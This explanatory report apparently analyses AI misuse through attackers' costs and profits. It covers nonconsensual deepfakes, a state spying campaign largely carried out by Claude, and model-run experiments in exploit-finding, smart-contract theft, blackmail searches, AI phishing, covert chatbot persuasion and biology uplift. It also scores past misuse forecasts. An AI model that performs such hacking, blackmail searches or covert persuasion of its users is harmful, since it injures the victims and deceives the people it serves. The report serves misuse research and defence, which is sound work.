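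Another group used 40 pornographic and deepfake models to advertise a service for creating social media accounts in bulk and earning advertising money from them. The models may have been worth making even if nobody paid for them, because they attracted customers to the service.

Even the supply of harmful models doesn't depend entirely on money. Wang and colleagues found links to payment pages, social media or other outside sites in the descriptions of 5,405 models, or 23%. The rest had no obvious connection to a business. Their developers may have earned money in ways the descriptions didn't reveal, but many were probably hobbyists who wanted the pictures themselves or enjoyed the recognition.

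Stricter rules on the largest site had little visible effect on production. The site tightened its content policy on 23 April 2025, and it had 451 new harmful models in April and 446 in May. The day after the change, a large number of its models appeared on an archive with no published content rules. Wang and colleagues describe this as a migration, but the archive copies models from other sites, so the archive's users may have been saving them without any action by the developers.

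Forecasters could have used the paid market for sexual fakes to anticipate what happened with Grok. If some people pay for these images, others presumably want them but find them too expensive, difficult or embarrassing to buy. In 2023, a seller on a hacking forum charged $1 for a fake nude. At that price, the 1.8 million sexualised images in Conger and colleagues' estimate would have cost users $1.8 million. But many were less explicit than a nude, and people probably would not have paid for most of them.

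A forecast based only on sellers' profits would have been wrong here. A free tool reduces what sellers can earn, but it can increase the number of pictures because people no longer need a seller.

### States with budgets instead of profits

A government can use AI to spy or spread propaganda without earning anything from it. Costs still matter because its agencies have limited budgets. An agency with $1 million could spy on 100 organisations at $10,000 each, or 500 if AI cut the cost to $2,000. A criminal would stop adding targets once the next one was likely to lose money, but an agency can continue as long as it considers the information worth having.

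In November 2025, Anthropic reported a spying campaign against about 30 organisations, including technology companies, banks, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Anthropic attributed it to a Chinese state-sponsored group, which succeeded in a small number of cases, and estimated that its model Claude had done 80% to 90% of the work. A forecaster could not have predicted the targets from how much money each had to steal, and would have learned more from knowing what the sponsoring government wanted to find out and whether AI agents could do the hacking.

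Propagandists also care about results that don't produce income. Marchal and colleagues found state-sponsored groups sharing AI images of urban decay and homelessness during foreign election campaigns. Musser's calculations about cheaper writing apply to these groups too, since a group that saves money on posts can produce more of them or spend the savings elsewhere.

The people who do the work may have simpler incentives. OpenAI's June 2025 threat report described a probably Chinese influence operation that used ChatGPT to write social media comments and an internal performance review. If managers reward employees for the number of posts, employees have a reason to write more, even if hardly anyone reads them. The same report traced a campaign praising the Philippine president to a marketing company, which presumably wanted a fee, while its client wanted political support.

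States sometimes misuse AI for money too. Anthropic reported in August 2025 that North Korean workers had used Claude to get remote jobs at large American technology companies under false identities, and then to do the work. Their wages help fund the government. This misuse resembles employment fraud by ordinary criminals, and a forecaster could have predicted it from the salaries and the sanctions that limit North Korea's other income.

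Almost all of these cases are public because an AI company detected them and chose to publish them. An outside company has no chance to notice misuse by a state agency that runs its own model. State-backed misuse is therefore probably more common than the records suggest, but we can't tell from them how much more common.

### Sorting the cases

Two questions help sort the cases. Would the people involved stop if they earned nothing? Did the abuse become much more common when a tool became easier to use? The answers are partly judgements because few of these cases have been tested experimentally.

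| Main explanation | Cases | What would reduce the abuse most |
|---|---|---|
| Money | Content farms, streaming fraud, investment fraud, paid nudify services, North Korean job fraud | Stopping the payments or making them harder to collect |
| Other motives | Espionage, state propaganda, political fakes, bullying with fake nudes | Protecting the targets and raising the cost or risk to the perpetrators |
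| Ease of use | Sexualised images made with Grok on X, many of the AI-written articles sent to Wikipedia | Removing the easy tool or adding guardrails |

A picture can belong in more than one row, as when a bully pays for a fake nude. If the service closed, a determined bully might find another, while someone who was only curious might give up. The third row consists largely of people with weak motives such as curiosity, who act only when it takes almost no effort.

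Espionage could also move towards the third row as AI agents become cheaper. Governments have always wanted more information than they could afford to collect, so a large fall in costs could lead to many more attacks even if their motives stayed the same.

The third group is the hardest to forecast from money, because each person gains so little. But a forecaster can look for signs that people already want to do something and that cost or effort is holding them back, such as paid services that do it or repeated attempts to get a chatbot to do it. Both signs existed for sexual fakes before December 2025. Someone who knew about them, and knew that xAI was about to offer free image editing to everyone on X, could reasonably have predicted a large increase in these fakes. Predicting a 14-fold rise in Grok's images within days would have been much harder.

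## Experiments on what AI can do and what it would earn

Incident records cover only abuse that has already happened. To anticipate new kinds, researchers can try the abuse themselves in a simulation or a supervised trial and measure how often it works and what each attempt costs. Income is harder to measure because they can't take anyone's money, so they usually have to guess what a victim would pay.

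Good estimates of success, cost and income would let forecasters calculate a method's profit, but they wouldn't show whether anyone will adopt it. Suppose an experiment finds that an AI-assisted fraud would earn $30 an hour. A fraudster who already makes $40 an hour from an old script has no reason to switch. One who makes $20 an hour would earn more by switching, but may never hear about the method.

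### Obscure software and tailored blackmail

Criminals mostly attack popular software, because finding a flaw takes a lot of work even in a program with few users. They also tend to make the same demand of every victim, because working out what each person would pay for takes too long. *LLMs unlock new paths to monetizing exploits* argues that AI could change both habits. A criminal could have a language model search thousands of little-used programs for easy flaws, or read each victim's files for blackmail material.

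The researchers gave Claude 3.7 Sonnet the code of 200 Chrome extensions, each with fewer than 1,000 users. The model reported 54 flaws. The researchers checked them by hand and found that 19 were real, three of them serious. Running the model cost $270, or $90 per serious flaw.

That figure doesn't include the time spent checking. If each check took half an hour and a criminal's time were worth $20 an hour, checking would add $540 and bring the total to $270 per serious flaw. An extension with 1,000 users would then have to earn the criminal more than 27 cents per user to cover that cost. The models of the time also couldn't turn these flaws into working attacks, so a criminal would have had to do that work. The paper concludes that the method was probably not profitable in 2025.

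The researchers searched half a million publicly available emails from Enron, a bankrupt energy company, for blackmail material. They asked Claude 3.5 Sonnet to describe the people each employee wrote to, and it correctly worked out that one man was having an affair with a coworker. In another test, a model looked through a million pictures from the web, and the researchers confirmed that 12 exposed sensitive financial information. At about a cent per picture, each find cost more than $800.

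| What the researchers demonstrated | What they had to infer |
|---|---|
| A model found 19 real flaws in 200 little-used extensions | Attackers could earn enough from so few users |
| A model found an affair in a company's emails | The employee would pay to keep it secret |
| A model filled in a $500 transfer on a bank's website for about $3 | A thief could collect the money |

The bank asks customers to confirm transfers to new recipients separately, so a real theft would not have worked this way.

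The case for future profits depends mainly on falling prices. Searching all the Enron emails for secrets would have cost several thousand dollars. At $3,000, that is $20 for each of the 150 employees, so a blackmailer who collects $500 from everyone who pays would need one employee in 25 to pay to break even. A lower price would reduce that threshold. As a precedent, the paper cites GPT-4o mini, which was better at finding passwords in emails than the original GPT-4 at less than a hundredth of the price.

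Improvements in models complicate the forecast. The 2025 paper focused on obscure programs partly because language models were not yet good at finding new flaws in popular ones. *Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits* (Cheng, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) describes a test using 41 known flaws in V8, the part of Chrome that runs code from websites. Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview took full control of V8 using 21 of the flaws, while no other model given the same tools succeeded with any. If criminals get models this good, they may have less reason to target programs that have 1,000 users, although companies also repair popular software faster.

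### Thefts that researchers can price

A smart contract is a program that holds and moves cryptocurrency without a person approving each payment. A flaw in one can let a thief take the money directly. Researchers can therefore measure what an attack would earn by running it on a copy of the blockchain, the public record of who owns what. In December 2025, Xiao, Killian and colleagues published a test of this kind, developed with Anthropic. It used 405 contracts that thieves had robbed between 2020 and 2025.

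Ten AI models together stole $550.1 million in simulated money from 207 of the contracts. But some of the models' training data may have included accounts of the original thefts. On contracts that thieves robbed after the models' training data ended, the three best models together took up to $4.6 million, 92% of it from two contracts.

These totals are income, not profit, because the researchers already knew that every contract had a flaw. To estimate profit, they had two models search 2,849 recent contracts with no known flaws. Each model found the same number of new flaws, two, worth $3,694 in total. For GPT-5, the search cost $3,476:

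$3,694 − $3,476 = $218 profit

The profit depended on finding both flaws. One was worth about $2,500 and the other about $1,200, so either alone would have left a loss. If similar batches of contracts contain an average of two such flaws, occurring independently, an attacker would find one or none about 40% of the time. But a single contract holding a lot of money could pay for many unsuccessful searches. The $2,500 flaw would have been worth nearly $19,000 a few months earlier, when the contract's market had more money in it.

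The calculation also leaves out the work of building the AI agent and laundering the money. But it covers more of the profit formula than most experiments do, since someone stealing from a smart contract doesn't need to persuade a victim or find a money mule. Four days after the model found the smaller flaw, a real attacker considered the flaw worth exploiting and took about $1,000. Xiao and colleagues don't say whether the attacker used AI.

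Cheng and colleagues repeated the test in May 2026 with 12 contracts that thieves had robbed since January. Mythos Preview succeeded on all 12 and took $35 million in simulation, $15 million more than the next-best model. Among Anthropic's recent models, simulated income had been doubling every 0.7 months. The rise from $4.6 million doesn't measure progress, because the two tests used different contracts and the result depends on how much money each contract held. The update didn't include a new search of contracts without known flaws, so it doesn't show how much the $218 profit would have grown.

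### Phishing emails for three cents

*A Large-Scale Study of Personalized Phishing using Large Language Models* (Czybik, Kouam and colleagues, 2026) tested whether AI can make personalised phishing scalable. The researchers sent emails to 7,741 employees of a German university as part of its security training. For employees with information about them online, a set of small AI models searched the web and wrote a personal message. A researcher wrote 100 other messages by hand, using the same kind of information.

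| Type of email | Delivered | Clicks | Click rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Personalised by AI | 3,177 | 330 | 10.4% |
| Personalised by a researcher | 99 | 24 | 24.2% |
| Generic, written by AI | 1,735 | 65 | 3.7% |
| Generic, written by people | 1,918 | 79 | 4.1% |

The researchers report a click rate of 10.0% of emails sent for the AI-personalised emails. They conclude that personalising almost tripled the click rate, but most people who got a generic email had no information about them online and may have differed in other ways. A fairer comparison is with the 600 people who had information online and whom the researchers randomly chose to get a generic email. About 6% of them clicked, so personalising the emails increased clicks by roughly three-quarters.

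The AI emails cost less than 3 cents each to research and write. Personalising all 3,310 cost about $100 and brought in roughly 140 more clicks than generic emails would have, or about 70 cents per extra click. Writing an email by hand took seven minutes. At $20 an hour, handwritten emails cost $2.33 each, or almost $10 per click, even with their much higher click rate.

A click earns an attacker nothing by itself. The researchers did not try to steal passwords, so they couldn't measure how many people would have given one up. A thief who is short of money mules would also gain little from 140 extra clicks. Townsend (2026), in *Phishing Research Challenges Conventional Security Awareness Testing*, describes an analysis of 2.47 million simulated attacks, which suggested that companies testing their own staff should measure how many people give away login details and how many report the email,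 as well as how many click.

The click rates may be low because the university had warned its staff to expect phishing. The researchers also set the spam filter to let their emails through, but this probably made little difference, since the filter flagged only one of 3,949 emails in a separate check.

Results vary a lot between experiments. Heiding, Lermen and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Large Language Models’ Ability to Automate Spear Phishing*, tested 101 people in four groups. Fully automated AI emails got 54% to click, the same as emails from human experts, compared with 12% for the control emails. The researchers estimated that automation could make large campaigns up to 50 times as profitable. A forecaster who used the 54% click rate instead of Czybik and colleagues' rate would expect about five times as many clicks from the same number of emails, and would still have to estimate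 what a click is worth.

More personal information doesn't always make a phishing email more effective. In the university experiment, people with the most information online were the least likely to click on a personalised email, at 6.3%. In *Engineered Persuasion*, Francia, Hansen and colleagues (2026) asked 180 American workers to rate AI phishing emails that used different amounts of detail about their jobs. Each extra level of detail made the emails 2.4 points more convincing on a 100-point scale, but wrong or vague details made people suspicious. The participants knew the emails were fake and only said what they would do, so these ratings are better evidence of why a message is convincing than of how many people it would fool.

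### Persuasion in an experiment and in ordinary use

AI can be very persuasive when someone is willing to listen. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) had AI models and people try to change strangers' minds in text chats. The AI was more persuasive than 56 elite debaters, including four world champions, even though the debaters had prepared for hours and could win cash prizes.

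One of their experiments used real money. Each of 2,888 people had a £1 bonus and could give any part of it to Save the Children. Before deciding, 1,528 chatted with Claude Opus 4.6, 1,019 with a professional canvasser, and 341 with a chatbot about something unrelated. Compared with the unrelated chat, the canvassers raised the average donation by 6.6 pence and the AI by 21.3 pence. About four and a half months later, the researchers gave participants another chance to donate, and the earlier conversations with the AI and the canvassers had no detectable effect.

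A scammer couldn't expect the same results, because the participants had agreed to take part in the chat, could lose no more than £1, and were giving to a well-known charity. The AI's advantage may also be hard to use in a romance scam. In an experiment on political opinions, the AI outperformed debaters who had practised against it, but not when the researchers limited it to messages of human length and speed. A scammer who pretends to be a person has to accept similar limits.

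Persuasion is much harder when people are using a chatbot for something else. In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) gave 3,160 Americans a chatbot for everyday tasks such as searching the web and writing code. For some of them, the chatbot covertly argued against their view of universal basic income (a regular government payment to everyone) for eight weeks, whenever the subject fitted the conversation. Another group used a normal chatbot and then had one openly persuasive conversation.

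| | Eight weeks of covert persuasion | One open conversation |
|---|---|---|
| Change in attitude, in standard deviations | 0.034 | 0.36 |
| Change in support for paying everyone $1,500 a month | 1 percentage point | 21 percentage points |

A standard deviation measures how much people's attitudes differ from one another. The 1-point change is small enough to be chance.

One reason for the difference is that the subject rarely came up. After five weeks, only a third of the people in the covert group had seen the chatbot mention it. The researchers then added economic news and suggested topics to the site, but 40% still never saw a mention. This happened even though they had picked a subject that fits many conversations about work and money, and had paid people to have at least ten conversations a week.

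The effect was small only partly because many people didn't hear the intended argument. The covert instructions increased the share who heard it by 51 percentage points. If hearing it had been as persuasive as the open conversation, the average effect would have been about 0.18 standard deviations, five times the measured effect. A few sentences in a conversation about something else were evidently much less persuasive than a whole conversation.

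People in the covert campaign group also rated the chatbot as more biased and were less willing to keep using it, so a company that ran such a campaign could lose customers. A test of how well the company's model argues would not measure either the small effect or the lost business.

Most fraudsters are in a different position from a company that secretly steers its users. An investment scammer, for example, talks at length with people who have answered an advertisement, so the open conversation may be the better guide to that kind of fraud.

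### Novices in a biology laboratory

Developers worry that AI could help someone without training make a biological weapon. This has no mass market, so a forecaster can't estimate revenue by multiplying customers by prices, but an uplift study can at least measure whether the AI helps.

In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026), Hong, Kleinman and colleagues randomly divided 153 people with little laboratory experience into two groups. Both groups could use the internet, but only one could use AI models, which lacked some of their usual safety filters. Over eight weeks, the participants worked alone on tasks resembling the steps needed to make a virus from its genetic sequence.

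Four of the 77 people with AI (5.2%) completed the core tasks, compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6%). But the AI group did better on four of the five individual tasks, though each difference could be due to chance. When the researchers combined the results, they estimated that AI made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a 95% range of 0.74 to 2.62. AI could therefore have lowered the chance of success, raised it a little or more than doubled it.

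So few people finished that the trial would probably have missed even a large benefit from AI. Experts and skilled forecasters had expected 12% of the internet group and 27% of the AI group to complete the core tasks. They overestimated how easy the work was and how much AI would help. Participants in both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model.

The trial ran from June to August 2025 and mostly tested models such as Claude Opus 4 and OpenAI's o3, so it can't show how much the much stronger models of late 2026 would help someone. Repeating it would take months, and the result might again be out of date. But participants' progress through the individual steps could reveal a benefit before many of them completed the whole task.

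### Do demonstrations predict adoption?

In the covert persuasion experiment, a model that could change people's minds in a direct conversation had little effect in ordinary use. This gives some support to the view of Hughes and colleagues at Cambridge that laboratory demonstrations predict adoption poorly.

*LLMs unlock new paths to monetizing exploits* argues for publishing demonstrations anyway, so that people can improve their defences before criminals adopt these methods. It predicts that criminals will do so as soon as the methods are profitable. Forum posts can't provide this warning, because they mention a method only after criminals have heard of it and started discussing it. For biological weapons, the first evidence of adoption could be an attack.

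The Cambridge objection is strongest against experiments that leave out the step that brings in the money. Finding an affair in someone's emails is little evidence of whether blackmail will spread, because nobody measured how many people would pay or how much work collecting the money would take. The objection is weaker for smart contracts because thieves already steal from them, so AI only has to make an existing crime cheaper. In November 2025, for example, one thief took more than $120 million from a trading service called Balancer.

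Demonstrations are also more useful for forecasting when researchers work out what would have to change for the method to become profitable. For the browser extensions, they would estimate the income from each user and the cost of checking reports, then repeat the test whenever a much better or cheaper model came out. They could then use an unprofitable result from 2025 to make a testable forecast instead of treating it as reassurance.

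Smart contracts are a good way to test whether adoption follows, because blockchains record thefts publicly. If AI has made contracts that hold little money worth searching, thefts of a few thousand dollars should become more common relative to large ones, and thieves should strike sooner after a contract appears. Researchers would have to allow for changes in the number of contracts and the money in them. If small thefts stayed rare for years while searches kept getting cheaper and more profitable in simulation, that would strongly support the Cambridge view.

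## Past misuse forecasts compared with what happened

Forecasts of AI misuse made from 2018 to 2020 are old enough to check, though it will take years to learn whether current demonstrations predict future crimes. Much early writing on the subject mixed forecasts, which state what will happen and roughly when, with warnings about what could happen if nobody acts. A warning can be worth heeding even if the harm never comes, whereas a forecast of that harm would be wrong.

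### Expectations in 2018

In *The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence*, Brundage, Avin and colleagues (2018) considered technology that already existed or was plausible within five years. They described the attacks they thought likely "if adequate defenses are not developed", and wrote that their scenarios were "not intended to be definitive forecasts". Yet the University of Cambridge's announcement of the report, *Global AI experts sound the alarm*, presented it as forecasting rapid growth in cybercrime and drone misuse over the next decade.

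One of the more testable forecasts was about spear phishing, which uses messages tailored to each victim. Tailoring takes skilled labour, so Brundage and colleagues expected automation to bring in more attackers, make more people worth attacking, and raise the share of phishing that is personalised. This is an argument about criminals' costs, much like Herley's. The German university experiment found that AI can now tailor an email for less than three cents. But the five-year forecast period ended in early 2023, and the FBI saw no notable increase in reported phishing that year. The FBI's figures don't separate personalised emails from generic ones, so they don't show whether the personalised share rose.

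Brundage and colleagues were right that people would use copied voices to impersonate others. They also suggested that chatbots might eventually pose as another person in a video chat. By March 2024, criminals had used a fake video call to take $25 million from a company. Brundage and colleagues also expected attacks on the weaknesses of AI systems themselves to become more typical, but there was little evidence of this by then. Nearly all such attacks in Marchal and colleagues' records were done for research.

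The same work cites a survey with a much clearer deadline. At Black Hat, a computer security conference, 62% of responding attendees believed attackers would use AI within 12 months. In February 2018, Brundage and colleagues knew of no publicly documented case. Attackers could have used AI secretly, though, since a victim may not be able to tell it from ordinary automation.

### Why OpenAI held back GPT-2

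In February 2019, OpenAI announced GPT-2, a text generator, but at first released only a much smaller version because of concerns about malicious use. OpenAI's *Better language models and their implications* (2019) listed four possible malicious uses: writing misleading news articles, impersonating people online, producing abusive or fake social media posts, and producing spam and phishing messages. People have since used AI for all four, mostly with later models. OpenAI gave no dates or probabilities, so the list was a warning rather than a forecast.

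In May 2019, OpenAI released a medium-sized version and explained some of the factors it had considered, including how easily people could use the model, how soon others might copy it, evidence of real misuse, and demand from people with beneficial purposes. In the explanation, OpenAI didn't mention what any of the four abuses would earn.

GPT-2 produced reasonable text about half the time on familiar topics. Musser later estimated that propagandists could break even with a model if about a quarter of its posts were usable. GPT-2's success rate doesn't show that it met this threshold, because usable propaganda has to argue for a particular position, which reasonable text doesn't necessarily do.

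By 2020, OpenAI had better evidence because its researchers had been watching forums where people discussed fraud, malware and disinformation. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners*, the GPT-3 paper, reports much discussion of misuse after GPT-2's announcement, but few experiments and no successful deployments afterward. The discussion also rose and fell with news coverage. Professional threat analysts saw no change in state-backed operations and thought language models might not be worth a large investment, because nobody had convincingly shown that the models were better than existing ways of producing text, and their output was still hard to control.

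The paper described the threat from low- and mid-skill abusers as "not immediate", but noted that much more reliable models could change this. It identified human checking as the bottleneck, because if a disinformation bot writes nonsense in one post out of 100, someone still has to read all 100 to find it.

This was closer to a real forecast, and events have broadly supported it. Hughes and colleagues found that forum members used AI for blogs, social media bots and romance scams after ChatGPT came out. However, the forecast had no date, and ChatGPT was also free and easy to use, so greater reliability may not have been the main reason they used it. The paper also predicted that AI would make phishing cheaper, but not which abuses would become common first.

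### Rating the profits of future crimes

University College London (UCL) organised a two-day workshop in February 2019 where 31 people rated crimes that AI might make possible over the next 15 years. Fourteen came from universities, ten from the public sector, including police and defence, and seven from private companies.

 *'Deepfakes' ranked as most serious AI crime threat* (2020), the announcement of the results, lists 20 such crimes.

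Small groups rated each crime separately on four scales:

- **Harm** to victims or society.
- **Criminal profit**, meaning how far the crime would achieve its purpose, whether that was money, terror or damage to someone's reputation.
- **Achievability**, including whether the technology was ready and available.
- **Difficulty of defeat**, meaning how hard the crime would be to prevent, detect or make unprofitable.

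For each scale, a group placed crimes on a grid with room for one at either end and four in the middle, which forced it to pick out extremes. The organisers scored the columns from −3 to +3, averaged the groups' scores and put the four scales on a common footing. They then calculated:

severity = the smaller of (achievability + difficulty of defeat) and (harm + profit)

A crime that scores 2 for profit, 1 for harm, −1 for achievability and 0 for difficulty of defeat has a severity of −1, because a profitable crime isn't a great threat if criminals can't carry it out. The formula also gives low scores to crimes that are easy but pointless. But it adds harm to profit, so a crime can rank highly because it would badly harm victims, even if few criminals would gain from it. The separate ratings are therefore a better guide than the severity score to what criminals might do.

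| Crime | Profit | Achievability | Later events |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fake audio and video | High | High | Fake celebrities promoted investment scams |
| Tailored phishing | High | High | It worked cheaply in experiments, but nobody knows how common it is |
| "Snake oil", or selling AI that doesn't work | High | Very high | Forum members sold each other fake access to Claude |
| Large-scale blackmail | High | Fairly low | A criminal used Claude Code to steal data from at least 17 organisations and demand ransoms |
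| AI-written fake news | Below average | Above average | NewsGuard counted 3,006 AI content farms, some of them spreading propaganda |

All three crimes that rated highly for both profit and achievability have happened in some form, although the evidence on tailored phishing comes mainly from experiments. But either rating alone would have identified them. Blackmail and fake news are more useful for comparing the ratings, because each crime scored differently on profit and achievability. Both have happened, and no count shows how common AI-assisted blackmail is, so this comparison can't establish that profit predicted misuse better than achievability did.

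The participants' reasoning about blackmail holds up well. They noted that blackmail is profitable only if the victim will pay more to hide the evidence than the blackmailer spent finding it, and that AI could cut the cost of searching. They rated fake news as unprofitable partly because they thought it was hard to make money from. They underestimated advertising, which had already made money for the website owners in Veles.

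Forgery, defined as fake art or music sold under a false name, ranked last. The participants reasoned that AI couldn't make a physical painting that would fool a gallery or an auction house. Michael Smith's AI songs later helped him collect millions in royalties, but his crime differed from the one they rated because his listeners were bots, so he didn't have to fool an expert.

The ratings also weren't independent of other warnings. News of GPT-2 broke during the workshop and reinforced the participants' view that AI-written fake news was achievable. The organisers acknowledge that current events, including worries about election interference, influenced the discussions.

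### Predicting the wrong abuser

The 20 crimes did not include making sexual images of real people without their consent, although such deepfakes already existed. Participants gave the closest category, AI-assisted stalking and abuse within relationships, a low harm rating because each case involved one victim and they saw no meaningful way to do it at scale. When Grok made it easy to undress people in images, each request still targeted a particular person, but the abuse reached a large scale because many people made such requests.

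Analysts have been wrong before about who would exploit a technology. *The PPOu Framework* (Goldstein and Sastry, 2024) describes a fear among US government analysts in the 1980s that publishing encryption source code would help the Soviet Union break into American networks. The threat that emerged came instead from criminals, who used encryption to hide activities such as sharing child sexual abuse material. The paper cites no source for this history, so the example is better as an illustration than as evidence.

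They suggest that such mistakes can come from mirroring, in which analysts assume that adversaries will misuse a system as the analysts would. A government analyst naturally thinks about what a rival government might do. Asking who would gain from unreadable messages might have brought criminals to mind. But incentives alone wouldn't have ruled out the Soviet threat, since Soviet spies had strong reasons to want access to American networks. The analysts also needed to ask whether the published code would help those spies get in.

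### The 2024 election deepfakes

In January 2024, the World Economic Forum called misinformation and disinformation the world's most severe short-term risk and said AI was amplifying false information that "could destabilize societies". Columbia Journalism Review's *Mindless Reply* (2024) quotes an Associated Press analysis warning that AI could transform American elections and "perhaps threaten democracy itself". Neither warning included a measure of how much disruption would prove it right.

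The computer scientists Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan had predicted that AI would not cause a flood of misinformation, because it makes false content cheaper to produce but not to distribute. In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *We Looked at 78 Election Deepfakes*, they checked this against every case in a *Wired* database of AI use in elections around the world in 2024. They found no intent to deceive in 39 of the 78 cases. In one of these, a Californian candidate who had lost his voice openly used a cloned one to speak to voters.

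Kapoor and Narayanan estimated that making something similar to each of the other 39 without AI would have cost no more than a few hundred dollars. They also cite a News Literacy Project count in which "cheap fakes", such as slowed-down or selectively cut videos, were seven times as common as AI-generated content in known misinformation about the US election.

Their analysis isn't a systematic review, and they were testing their own prediction. Another database listed 133 election deepfakes, though it covered a longer period, and neither list could include fakes that nobody noticed. Still, journalists were looking hard for political deepfakes in 2024, so such short lists are some evidence that there wasn't a flood of them.

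Several explanations are plausible:

- **Incentives.** *Generative Propaganda* (2025) found that political consultants, influencers and other creators tended to make their use of AI obvious, or to use it to promote someone, because this reduced their legal and reputational risks. A campaign caught faking a video of its opponent could lose more than it gained.
- **Weak effects.** Kapoor and Narayanan argue that misinformation mostly reaches people who already agree with it, so more of it competes for the same audience. They doubt that many people believed an AI clone of President Biden's voice that told New Hampshire voters not to vote in a primary.
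- **Defences.** After that robocall, the US Federal Communications Commission ruled that existing law on robocalls covered cloned voices, and it later fined the consultant responsible $6 million, according to *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026). India's election commission told parties to remove deepfakes within three hours of learning about them, but its advisory had no statutory force.

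Fear of reputational damage should deter small, obscure accounts less than candidates, and data from the 2025 Canadian election fit this. *Deepfakes in the 2025 Canadian Election* (Livernoche, Musulan et al., 2025) examined 187,778 posts with images on X, Bluesky and Reddit during election week. Most of the accounts that posted many deepfakes on X had modest followings, and several of them mainly shared defamatory or conspiratorial images. Accounts with large followings seldom posted deepfakes. This pattern could also arise because there are far more small accounts, and because extreme accounts may have trouble attracting followers.

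The study's detection software flagged 5.9% of the images as AI-made. In a test, it caught 77.9% of AI-made images and wrongly flagged 0.8% of real ones. If those rates held, about 6.6% of the images were AI-made, and roughly one in eight of the flagged images was real. Most of the flagged images were apparently not harmful in themselves, and politically harmful ones received only 0.1% of views on X. Realistic fake news pictures were rare but got more views than most other political fakes, so a small number of convincing ones could still matter. The study didn't measure whether any of them changed a vote.

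Meanwhile, political campaigns have come to use AI routinely. *Measuring Generative AI Content in Political Campaigns* (Gueorguieva, Tran and Weber, 2026) analyzed websites, emails and X posts from 12,977 US candidates between 2023 and 2025. Detectable AI content rose significantly, and campaigns often didn't disclose it. Challengers used more of it than incumbents, perhaps because they had less money for staff.

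State laws on deceptive AI content seemed to make little difference. Candidates subject to these laws used modestly less AI in federal races, but not in state or local ones. This is weak evidence that the laws fail, because they mostly target deception and the study counted all AI content, including honest descriptions of a candidate's policies.

Gueorguieva and colleagues also cite a Wesleyan Media Project figure of nearly $80 million spent on broadcasting AI ads in the 2026 election cycle. The figure excludes the cost of making the ads and doesn't show how many were deceptive, so we can't tell from it whether voters in the November 2026 midterms saw more political fakes than in 2024.

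### Scoring the forecasts

In this table, confidence means confidence in the score, not in the original forecast.

| Forecast or warning | Basis | Outcome by late 2026 | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attackers will use AI within 12 months (Black Hat survey) | Opinions of conference attendees | No public evidence by February 2018 | Low |
| A larger share of phishing will be personalised (2018) | Lower labour costs | Cheap and effective in tests, but the share is unknown | Low |
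| People will use fake voices and video to impersonate others (2018) | Capability | Happened | High |
| People could use text generators for fake news, impersonation, fake posts and spam (2019) | Capability | Happened, mostly with later models | High |
| More reliable models will attract abusers (2020) | Forum monitoring and abusers' costs | Broadly right, though the cause is uncertain | Medium |
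| AI forgery is the least worrying of 20 crimes (2020) | Expert ratings | Missed the money in AI music, but that was a different crime | Low |
| AI fakes could disrupt the 2024 elections | Capability and expert concern | Little sign of disruption | Medium |
| AI won't cause a flood of election misinformation | Limits on distribution and demand | Supported in 2024 and in Canada in 2025 | Medium |

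The two best-scoring warnings based mainly on capability, from 2018 and 2019, named kinds of misuse but didn't estimate how common each would be. The forecasts that accounted for costs or bottlenecks came closer to explaining when people would misuse AI and what might hold them back. But there are only a few forecasts of each type, and they aren't a random sample.

Vague forecasts look better in hindsight because a broad enough category will eventually match something. Fake access to Claude counts as "snake oil" in the UCL exercise, but the participants were thinking of con artists who sell useless technology to governments and large companies. A fair scorer would define success before looking for examples, and would also give credit for low ratings that held up. For instance, burglar robots small enough to enter through a cat flap were rated low, and they don't seem to have become a major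 problem.

The forecasters gave no probabilities, so nobody can calculate how accurate they were. The survey's 62% is the share of people who expected an attack, not the probability they gave it. Uneven reporting also makes the forecasts harder to check, as it does with incident records. The UCL forecasts run until about 2034, so it is too early to call any of those crimes a false alarm.

Some forecasts of misuse may have been wrong because people acted on the warnings. OpenAI's delay in releasing the full GPT-2 model could have prevented some early misuse. But the delay can't be the whole explanation, because OpenAI released the model in November 2019 and its researchers still knew of no successful deployments for misuse when they published the GPT-3 paper the following May. Prevention is harder to rule out for the 2024 elections, because the robocall fine and publicity about deepfakes may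 have discouraged other consultants. Researchers could test this by comparing elections where the authorities punished an early deepfake with similar ones where they did nothing.

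## What incentives add to capability evaluations

Goldstein and Sastry propose three stages for judging how likely people are to use an AI system for a particular abuse: plausibility, performance and observed use. These stages follow a preliminary step of choosing which abuses to investigate. Their framework mostly covers testing systems and watching users, but evidence about incentives would be useful at every step.

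| Step | Question | Incentive data to add |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing misuses | Which abuses should researchers investigate? | What platforms pay for and what criminals already sell |
| Plausibility | Can the system do it at all? | How much effort an abuser would spend trying |
| Performance | How well does it do it, compared with other tools? | What a success earns and what the other steps cost |
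| Observed use | Do people actually do it? | Why they do it, and what would make them stop |

Goldstein and Sastry suggest choosing misuses by asking experts, studying how people misused earlier technology, reviewing published lists of risks, noting what worries policymakers and looking for a system's weak points. Researchers could do all of this and still miss Michael Smith's streaming fraud, so they should also list everything that online platforms pay for. That list would still miss some dangers, such as an AI system that imitates voices and breaks into air traffic control radio. Goldstein and Sastry think researchers might overlook this danger, and there is no obvious way to make money from it.

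Researchers usually test whether a misuse is plausible by red-teaming, or trying to make a system do something harmful, as an attacker would. If they fail, they can't be sure that the system is incapable of it, because small changes to a request can change the result. In one experiment, a model did better when the request began with "Take a deep breath". Testers therefore have to decide when to stop, and considering an attacker's incentives can help them do so. Someone who hopes to make $50 may give up after an hour, while a spy agency could spend months retraining a model. However, people share tricks online, so someone who makes little effort can use methods that a more determined attacker found.

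The performance stage requires a comparison with existing tools. In a 2023 exercise at MIT, students got chatbots to suggest four viruses or bacteria that could cause a pandemic and to explain how to make them. The exercise didn't test whether the students could have done just as well with Google, and later studies that made such comparisons had less clear results. A fraudster makes a similar comparison when deciding whether a new tool is worth the trouble of switching.

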